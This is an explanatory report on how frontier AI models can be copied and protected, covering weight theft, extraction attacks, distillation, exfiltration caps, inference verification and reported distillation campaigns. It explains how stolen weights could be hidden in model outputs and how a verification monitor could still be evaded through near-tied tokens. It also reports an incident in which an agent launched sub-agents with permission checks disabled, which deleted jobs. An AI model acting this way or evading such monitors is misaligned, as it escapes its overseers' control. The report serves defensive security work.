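# Protecting frontier AI models from extraction and copying: the legal and technical tools

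## What can be copied from an AI model, and how

Frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their best models closed, which means that customers send questions and receive answers while the model stays on computers that the developer or a partner controls. A rival who wants the same abilities for less money can try to take the model itself or train an imitation on its answers. Developers and governments use many tools against both, including computer security, checks on customers, contracts, trade secret law and export controls. How well each one works depends on what the copier wants.

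### The parts of a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of GPT-4's vocabulary as about 100,000 tokens. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model computes the logits using numbers called weights, or parameters, which are adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

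Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is text that comes before the final answer, such as the steps in solving a math problem.

Customers' software reaches a closed model through an API, an interface that takes requests and returns answers, and the provider decides how much information it returns. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) ranked the options for models that sort inputs into classes in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. The least revealing API returns only the most likely label. More revealing ones add a confidence score, then scores for several labels or all of them, and finally the raw logits. The same scale applies to language models, where the "label" is the next token.

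### Taking the weight file

The most direct way to copy a model is to steal the file that holds its weights. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said this file is several terabytes for today's leading models, which makes removing it "non-trivial but possible". The thief needs a way into the developer's systems, or an insider, and then enough computing hardware to run the model.

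A thief who copies the model's weights has its full abilities and can modify it or build on it without the research team or the months of work needed to create it. The training data and the developer's methods are separate secrets that the weights file doesn't contain. Someone with only the weights could run and retrain the model but would still have to work out how to make its successor.

### Calculating the weights from the answers

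A copier who can't reach the file might try to work out its contents from outside. For very simple models this takes little more than school algebra. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed it on logistic regression, a model that multiplies each of $d$ input numbers by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and turns the sum into a confidence value:

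$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

Rearranged, this is $w\cdot x+\beta = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$. The copier chose $x$ and the API returned $c$, so each query gives one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ queries are normally enough to solve for all of them. Tramèr and colleagues trained two such models in their own accounts on Amazon's machine-learning service, as stand-ins for a victim's, and extracted them with 650 and 1,485 queries. The copies agreed with the originals on every test input. When an API returned labels without confidence values, their attacks still worked but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

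Neural networks are much harder to copy, and for many of them the exact weights cannot be recovered even in principle. Jagielski and colleagues point out that in a common type of network, doubling all the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out doesn't change the network's answers. Answers alone can therefore identify only a family of equivalent networks. In practice this doesn't hinder the copier, since every network in the family gives the same answers.

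The larger trouble is the distance between laboratory targets and commercial language models. Carlini and colleagues listed the reasons why the exact methods known in 2024 didn't carry over: commercial models take tokens as inputs where the attacks needed freely adjustable numbers, they contain components the attacks couldn't handle, they return answers of limited precision, and they are orders of magnitude larger. (Carlini and colleagues did recover the last layer of some production models by a different method.)

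Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) have since overcome some of those obstacles at small scale. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, they recovered a complete transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times. Their largest block had just over a million parameters, and the attack used 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1% in the least precise number format they tried, and by far less in the more precise ones.

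The conditions favored the attacker, who knew the architecture, could feed in any vector of numbers instead of real tokens, and saw the block's whole output vector. The block was synthetic and had no positional encoding, the component that represents word order. A concurrent method that Zheng and colleagues describe handles several stacked blocks, but it needs the outputs at every position in the text and extremely precise arithmetic. Commercial APIs don't provide this kind of access or precision. Size is also an obstacle, since a file of several terabytes, at two bytes per weight, holds more than a trillion weights, over a million times as many as Zheng and colleagues recovered. Calculating a whole frontier model from its answers looks unlikely for now.

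### Distillation from full probabilities

The third route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, instead of copying the teacher's weights. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the method under that name, as a way to compress large models into small ones that are cheaper to run. The method uses the small probabilities that a trained model gives to wrong answers, because their relative sizes show which wrong answers are closest to being right.

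These probabilities are often tiny, so Hinton and colleagues divide the logits by a "temperature" $T$ before applying the softmax. If the teacher's logits are $v_i$ and the student's are $z_i$, then

$$p_i=\frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},\qquad L_{\text{soft}}=-\sum_i p_i\ln q_i .$$

Training changes the student's weights to lower $L_{\text{soft}}$, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. When the right answer is known, Hinton and colleagues add the ordinary loss, $-\ln q_{\text{correct}}$ at $T=1$, weighted less heavily. They multiply $L_{\text{soft}}$ by $T^2$ because its effect on the student's weights would otherwise shrink as the temperature rises.

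In a made-up example, the text so far is "The capital of Tanzania is", and only three tokens matter: "Dodoma" (correct), "Dar" (the start of Dar es Salaam, the former capital) and "purple". The teacher's logits for these tokens are 6, 3 and 0, and the student's are 3, 0 and 0.

| Token | Teacher, $T=1$ | Teacher, $T=3$ | Student, $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodoma | 95.0% | 66.5% | 57.6% |
| Dar | 4.7% | 24.5% | 21.2% |
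| purple | 0.2% | 9.0% | 21.2% |

The loss at $T=3$ is

$$-(0.665\ln 0.576+0.245\ln 0.212+0.090\ln 0.212)\approx 0.886,$$

against a minimum of about 0.832 for a student that matches the teacher perfectly. The slope of the loss with respect to each student logit is $(q_i-p_i)/T$, or about −0.030, −0.011 and +0.041. A training step therefore raises the scores of "Dodoma" and "Dar" and lowers that of "purple". From this one example the student picks up the right answer and also which wrong answer is the plausible one.

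Hinton and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits show how much a small network can learn from a teacher model's probabilities. The small network made 146 errors on the test set when trained in the ordinary way, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's probabilities. The teacher itself made 67. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because the first small network had none of the usual safeguards against overfitting. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single number, the network's built-in bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

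### Distillation from text alone

A copier of a closed model usually has no such probabilities. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, describes text as all that a copier gets from models such as GPT-5 or Claude. The standard procedure is then to treat the teacher's answers as if they were correct answers and fine-tune the student on them, that is, to continue training a model that already works. For prompts $x_i$ and teacher's answers $y_i$, the loss that *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives for this widely used form is, in slightly different notation,

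$$L_{\text{text}}=-\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ln P_S\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<t}\right),$$

where $P_S$ is the student's probability for the $t$-th token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

In the Tanzania example, the teacher would most likely write "Dodoma", and the copier would receive only that token. A training step on it raises the probability of "Dodoma" and lowers those of "Dar" and "purple" by equal amounts, so it doesn't teach the copier's model that "Dar" is a near miss and "purple" is nonsense. The copier could recover that difference by asking the question a thousand times, since "Dar" would appear about 47 times and "purple" about twice. The teacher's full set of probabilities would show the same difference in one query.

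Text-only access also rules out some newer methods. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the copier scores each token using the teacher's probabilities, so the student trains on its own mistakes. This requires the teacher's next-token probabilities over a shared vocabulary, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes, and closed agents don't expose them.

A copier first chooses prompts, aiming either at general ability or at one valuable skill such as coding. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, consider the narrow kind the more relevant threat because copying general ability takes prompts from many fields and a large budget. Copiers don't have to write all the prompts themselves. To build Alpaca, an early imitation of an OpenAI model, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford started from 175 examples written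 by people and had the OpenAI model produce more in the same style, which gave them 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500.

Distillation can work much better when the collected answers include the reasoning. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, distilled a 14-billion-parameter open model into a 7-billion one with 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general tasks. The student solved 67.8% of a set of competition math problems after training on full worked answers, and 31.4% after training on final results only. Training on final results only didn't lower its programming score, probably because a program already contains most of the reasoning behind it. Both models came from the same family, so the figures may not apply to other pairs.

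A careful copier then filters the model's answers, either by asking each question several times and combining the answers or by checking the answers and discarding the wrong ones. Jiang describes both methods, though Jiang's copier used neither. Checking works well for math and code because software can do it.

The fine-tuning comes next, and it is cheap if someone else has already built the student model. Taori and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B for three hours on eight chips for under $100. Much of what such a student can do comes from its earlier training, which is one reason Toner told the Senate that distillation can speed up or replace certain phases of development but can't "steal" a model wholesale.

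The teacher can also serve as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A copier can send the student's answers to the teacher with a marking scheme and use the marks as the reward, so it needs only scores from the teacher, not the teacher's own answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes this use of its model Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek, in one of three campaigns that together made over 16 million exchanges.

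### Matching the score and matching the behavior

A copy can match the original model on a test and still be rather different from it. In a blind comparison, five of the student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. Yet Alpaca gave false answers more often than the OpenAI model did. In one example that Taori and colleagues published, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

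Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two goals for a copy. Accuracy is the share of inputs the copy answers correctly, while fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. Functional equivalence is the extreme case of fidelity, where the two models agree on every possible input.

A copy can come close to the original model's accuracy after few queries. Jagielski and colleagues trained a copy that was right on 95.8% of photographs of house numbers, compared with 97.4% for the original, after querying the original on only 250 images. (The copier also had the rest of the training images, without labels.) There is a limit to fidelity, which is how often the copy gives the same answer as the original. In another experiment, on small pictures of clothing, copies trained on the original's answers agreed with it on 93.4% of test images and about 60% of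 random noise images. Giving the copies the same starting weights and order of training data as the original raised agreement on the test images only to 93.7%. The remaining disagreement came from tiny irregularities in how the chips do arithmetic, which training magnifies.

A commercial rival mostly wants accuracy, so the ceiling offers little protection. It matters more for behavior that ordinary tests don't measure. Anthropic argues that a model built through unauthorized distillation is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping with bioweapons. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) warns that a teacher's undesirable behavior may pass to the student, so the same copy could have both problems.

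### Distillation as ordinary practice

Most of the copying described in this section is also routine engineering. Google distills its large Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Gemini Flash series, and Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" that leading developers apply to their own models. Makers of open models also use it. Besides Alpaca, Jiang names Vicuna and WizardLM as small open models that gained abilities from the outputs of closed ones. When a teacher's weights are public, as with the Qwen model that Diao and colleagues distilled into smaller ones, anyone who runs it can also read the full probabilities. Distillation gives researchers cheap models that they can inspect, and according to *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, it also benefits schools and users with little computing power.

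Distillation is unauthorized when the developer of the teacher model has not permitted it. When Taori and colleagues built Alpaca, OpenAI's terms already barred customers from using its model to develop competitors, and the team gave this as one reason for restricting Alpaca to academic research. According to Toner, people in the field largely accept such research as long as the result doesn't compete commercially with the teacher. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use the term "distillation attacks" when a rival does it, though the queries may look the same as a researcher's.

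The tools differ roughly by the route of copying. Security for the developer's computers and staff protects the weight file, backed by trade secret law. Withholding logits and probabilities makes calculating weights slower and more expensive, though still possible, and limits distillers to plain text. Distillation from text is the hardest to stop, because the answers are what customers pay for. To hinder it, developers can hide reasoning traces, check who their customers are, audit queries, or alter answers so that they make poor training material. Watermarks and fingerprints can help show afterwards that copying took place. Developers and governments can then use contracts, lawsuits, export controls and sanctions against the copier, if they can identify and reach them.

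## Keeping the weights from being stolen

A rival who steals a model's weights also gets the abilities that the developer doesn't offer to everyone. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only invited organizations may use. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document of that name, the difference is that Anthropic runs Fable 5 with more classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. A thief could run Fable 5's weights without the classifiers and would in effect have Mythos 5.

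### Where the weights are and who might take them

The developer can't lock the weights file away, because the chips that run the model need it. During training, the computers regularly save copies of the unfinished weights. After training, the developer copies the weights to inference servers, which answer customers' requests. Many of these servers are in data centers owned by cloud companies. Backups and research experiments add more copies.

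*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) mentions break-ins to development systems and theft of backups, but treats inference servers as a particular concern. These servers hold the weights and must exchange data with the outside world, often hundreds of gigabytes a day per data center, so a thief could hide stolen weights in the traffic.

The thief could be an outsider who breaks in over the network, or an insider such as an employee, a contractor or someone who works for the cloud company. In one insider case, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI secrets, though not weights. A government can use hackers and insiders together, and it can afford zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

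### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for how well a developer protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated how feasible each one is for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded governments, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* lists the nine categories of attack, which include running unauthorized code and using stolen credentials.

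Nevo and colleagues then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which attackers a system at that level can probably stop. Rinberg and colleagues summarize the levels as follows:

| Level | What the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
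| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions |

The institutions that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop are mainly government hacking units. SL5 doesn't guarantee protection against them, since its definition requires only that a developer could "plausibly" claim to stop most of their operations. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a set of requirements published in May 2026, these attackers have expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. A developer therefore can't test its defenses against everything they might try.

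### Limiting who and what can reach the weights

Most of the basic controls reduce the number of people and programs that can open the weights file. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls, several of which would hinder a hacker who had tricked an engineer into revealing a password. The hacker would also need the engineer's hardware security key, a small physical device, and would have to connect from an authorized computer. For privileged operations, the connection must also come from an approved network location. Engineers whose accounts have special powers over the cloud systems must log in again every hour, so a hijacked session soon expires. A second person must approve access to the weights. Allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run, keeps the hacker from installing tools, and dividing the network into segments makes it harder to move from one system to the next.

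Two-person approval is the main obstacle for a corrupt employee, who already has the password, the key and the right computer. It works only if the second person examines the request, and an attacker who controls the approval software can bypass both people. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well Anthropic's version works, because the company redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that readers can't tell which six.

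Programs with access need limits as well, and AI agents have made this harder. In one incident that Anthropic disclosed, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. None of them were monitored, and Anthropic found out only because one deleted many computing jobs, probably by mistake. Nobody stole anything, but an agent under a thief's control could have had the same freedom, and copying a file is much less noticeable than deleting people's work. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

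Encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing is a way to protect them during use:

1. When a server starts, its processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
2. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the key that decrypts the weights.
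3. The server decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, which other programs on the machine and the cloud company's administrators can't read.

This is most useful in data centers that the developer doesn't own. It fails if the approved software has a flaw that lets an attacker take control of it, or if an insider puts a malicious program on the approved list. Researchers have broken several designs of this kind, some by attaching equipment to the machine's memory. The approved software still has to send answers to customers, so a thief who controls it has a way to get the weights out.

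### Limiting how much data can leave

Frontier models are so large that a cap on outgoing data can delay a thief for days or months. Take a model with a trillion weights of one byte each, which makes a file of 1 terabyte, or $8\times10^{12}$ bits. If the developer's network equipment lets out no more than 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes

$$\frac{8\times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{7}\ \text{bits per second}} = 800{,}000\ \text{seconds}\approx 9.3\ \text{days}.$$

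A thief who wants to avoid an unusual connection could hide the weights in the answers that the servers send to customers. If those answers total 4 gigabytes a day, stealing a 1,000-gigabyte file would take at least $1000/4=250$ days.

That minimum assumes that every byte of every answer is stolen data, which customers would notice immediately. To keep the answers readable, the thief must use steganography, hiding the data in the word choices of ordinary-looking text. Four gigabytes of English is roughly a billion tokens. If each token carried one hidden bit, the transfer would take 8,000 days, or about 22 years. The true rate depends on how unpredictable the model's wording is, because the best methods can hide nearly as many bits as the text's entropy, according to Rinberg and colleagues.

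Compression shortens all these times. Lossless compression, which preserves every weight exactly, usually saves only a modest amount because trained weights contain few repeated patterns. Rounding each weight to fewer bits saves much more, and developers routinely do it to run models more cheaply.

| Bits per weight | File size | At 10 megabits per second | Filling 4 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
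| 8 | 1,000 GB | 9.3 days | 250 days |
| 4 | 500 GB | 4.6 days | 125 days |
| 2 | 250 GB | 2.3 days | 63 days |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits often does little damage, while rounding to 2 bits usually does more. But a thief may accept a damaged copy and repair some of the damage with further training, so the developer should base the cap on the smallest file still worth stealing.

The cap also has to apply to the combined output of all the servers. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. With a cap of 10 megabits per second on each server and no overall cap, even 1,000 servers could send out the 1-terabyte file in a little over 13 minutes.

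The cap gives the developer time. Rinberg and colleagues point out that security staff have a chance to notice and stop a leak that takes days or weeks, and that the model may no longer be worth much after a leak that takes months or years. However, a successful service can't set its cap very low, because it has to send answers to its customers. At 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, the cap alone would delay the theft of a 1-terabyte file by only a day.

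### Checking that the answers came from the model

A developer with that much traffic can try to detect stolen data hidden in the answers. Simple filters flag patterns such as long strings of numbers. A better filter uses another language model to measure how surprising the text is, since weights disguised as text tend to look like gibberish. Rinberg and colleagues explain that a skilled thief can defeat both by choosing only among words that would sound natural.

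Their own method uses the fact that a language model's choices aren't truly random. The software generates its "random" numbers from a starting number, the seed, and anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get almost the same answer. In a common procedure called the Gumbel-Max trick, the software draws a noise value $g_i$ for each possible token, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability $p_i$, and picks the token with the highest total:

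$$\text{chosen token}=\arg\max_i\,(\ln p_i+g_i).$$

In the earlier example about the capital of Tanzania, the model gave "Dodoma" a probability of 95.0%, "Dar" 4.7% and "purple" 0.2%. Suppose the seed produces the noise values below.

| Token | $\ln p_i$ | Noise $g_i$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodoma | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Dar | −3.05 | 1.10 | −1.95 |
| purple | −6.05 | 0.50 | −5.55 |

With this seed, an honest server picks "Dodoma". A thief who controls the server might send "Dodoma" for a 0 and "Dar" for a 1. A filter that checks only probabilities would have to allow "Dar", because an honest server picks it about one time in 21. A verifier with the seed can calculate that the answer this time should have been "Dodoma", by a margin of 2.1.

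The verifier can't always require an exact match, because chips make tiny rounding errors that vary between runs. When two tokens have almost equal totals, an honest server might pick either. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely each token is given these errors and flag those that are too unlikely. The thief can still hide some data by choosing between tokens that are nearly tied.

A separate, isolated server does the checking. It can process a finished answer in one pass, typically with 3 to 10 times the throughput of generating the answer token by token. The thief must not be able to choose the seeds, because they could then try one seed after another until an honest-looking answer happened to carry the right bits.

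Rinberg and colleagues calculate that for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the check limits the data a thief can smuggle out to less than 0.5% of the traffic. The check wrongly flags less than 1% of honest output according to the paper's abstract, and 0.01% according to its introduction. With 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Rounding the weights from 8 bits to 2 would cut that minimum to 50 days, which is still long enough for security staff to find the intruder by other means.

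These figures apply to a thief who wants to stay undetected. One who doesn't mind being caught can send the data quickly and hope to finish before anyone cuts the connection. The check also covers only the model's answers, so it doesn't prevent the theft of a backup. Rinberg and colleagues exclude the case of a model that reveals its own weights as intended behavior. Their tests used open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models.

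Researchers are still developing the idea. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) concerns "anytime-valid" statistics, which let a monitor check the evidence continuously without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. One of Rinberg's co-authors works at Anthropic, but the ten controls in the company's August report do not include verification of answers.

### What developers promise and what they achieve

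Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, as a "voluntary framework", and issued three new versions of it between late April and early July 2026. According to the appendix on weight security in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's current protections, called ASL-3, are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that use new chains of zero-days. (ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and doesn't correspond to RAND's SL3.) The company therefore undertakes to stop an ordinary competitor, but not one that has a capable government's help. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop the attackers it leaves out.

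In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments, saying that RAND carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Faisal adds that Reuters could not verify the *Financial Times* report.

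The exact security level is therefore uncertain. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and that a few might have started on parts of SL4, but stressed that nobody states this publicly. Anthropic's objection doesn't affect the more important conclusion, since Anthropic concedes in its own report that it can't reliably stop the most capable governments.

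Rosen thinks the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow their research, which gives a company in a close race a reason to delay them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that AI developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies, which would help them deal with attacks they have never seen.

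Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more potential ways in. It also says that AI models are improving faster than defenses, so determined attackers may become too sophisticated for developers to stop reliably.

### Copying that leaves the weights in place

A developer's methods are harder to guard than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes these methods as techniques and know-how spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, some of which an employee could pass on in a short conversation. A cap on outgoing data would not prevent that. RAND counts 44 ways to attack such knowledge and proposes a separate set of five security levels for it.

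Access to a model is also easier to obtain than its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors took no weights. Someone with such a key could still have collected the model's answers to train another model.

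Most distillers don't need a stolen key. Anthropic has accused seven Chinese developers of unauthorized distillation from Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's statement that all of them used generally available models. Better security for the weights would not have stopped them, because they collected answers that Anthropic's servers were supposed to send. Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more worthwhile by comparison as it makes distillation harder by checking customers more strictly and making its answers less useful for training.

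## What is known about extraction campaigns

An extraction campaign is organized, large-scale querying of a model, usually through many accounts, to collect training data. Most published figures on these campaigns come from the American companies that say they were targeted, above all Anthropic, and are based on logs that outsiders can't inspect. US government agencies have made further accusations, some of which conflict with the models' release dates.

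### The first counts, in February 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all made accusations within two weeks. On February 12, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using new methods to get around OpenAI's defenses. According to The News, OpenAI had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" reach its models through outside routing services that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the answers automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

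Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Because the prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, Google inferred that the senders wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says it recognized the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. It named no company, and it attributed such campaigns in general to researchers and private firms worldwide, not only in China.

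On February 23, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), and over 13 million to MiniMax.

Anthropic first had to recognize that separate accounts were part of the same campaign. A single request for expert data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. Anthropic connected groups of accounts to companies by comparing IP addresses, request metadata and the servers involved. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

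The evidence linking the campaigns to the three companies varies in strength. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. If the data are as Anthropic describes them, these are strong links. For MiniMax, it relied on request data and infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product plans. It also saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. That fits a company looking for the best available model to copy, but many ordinary customers also switch on the first day.

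### Larger numbers in the summer

On June 10, Anthropic wrote to US senators about a bigger campaign. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported higher figures again and brought the number of developers accused since February to seven. Anthropic gave counts for five of them. The daily averages below are those counts divided by the length of each period, taking May to July as 92 days.

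| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals cover periods of such different lengths that they are a poor way to rank the campaigns. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and early June, so adding them together would count some exchanges twice.

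Also, not every exchange becomes a training example. Anthropic says that Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to its requests, then turned the results into training data for three versions of Qwen. This is distillation in the ordinary sense. But Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own development systems, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected.

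Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and it saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing the same to selected users of coding tools. Some of the forwarded requests contained working passwords and surveillance records, and the customers presumably did not know they were sending these to an American company.

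### The resale market

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Resellers known as "transfer stations" meet the demand. A reseller opens thousands of accounts under false identities, often with stolen credit cards, and may also use stolen API keys. It forwards its customers' requests through these accounts, switching to another when Anthropic bans one. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

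SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that these services charge a fraction of the official price. Stolen cards and keys partly explain the low prices. The services can also sell the same exchange twice, first to the user who asked the question and then, as a transcript, to an AI developer. Anthropic says that SenseTime, one of the seven developers, trained on transcripts it bought from such services.

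According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect customers' exchanges with the models. This is plausible, but the product list alone doesn't prove it, because any reseller might leave out Chinese models that customers in China can buy directly.

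Because of the resale market, the campaign figures could be too low or too high. A developer who buys transcripts never sends Claude a request, so Anthropic can't tell from its logs how much that developer collected. One pool of accounts can also serve many customers, so Anthropic would overcount if it assigned all of a pool's traffic to one company. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In an unrelated case, an account used to write a grant application for virus research turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen customers. Anthropic doesn't explain in its report how it divided the traffic from shared pools.

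### The US agencies' advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and recommend countermeasures to American developers. Unlike the advisory, Anthropic's list includes Xiaomi and SenseTime but not StepFun.

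The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction, and that awareness is a much weaker charge than sponsorship. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* says that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it.

The advisory's most detailed charge concerns DeepSeek, and its dates are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek took data from twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1, but they also say R1 came out in early 2025. The table compares the two DeepSeek models with the ten listed models that can be dated with confidence.

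| Model | First public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| *DeepSeek-V3* | *December 2024* |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | *January 2025* |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

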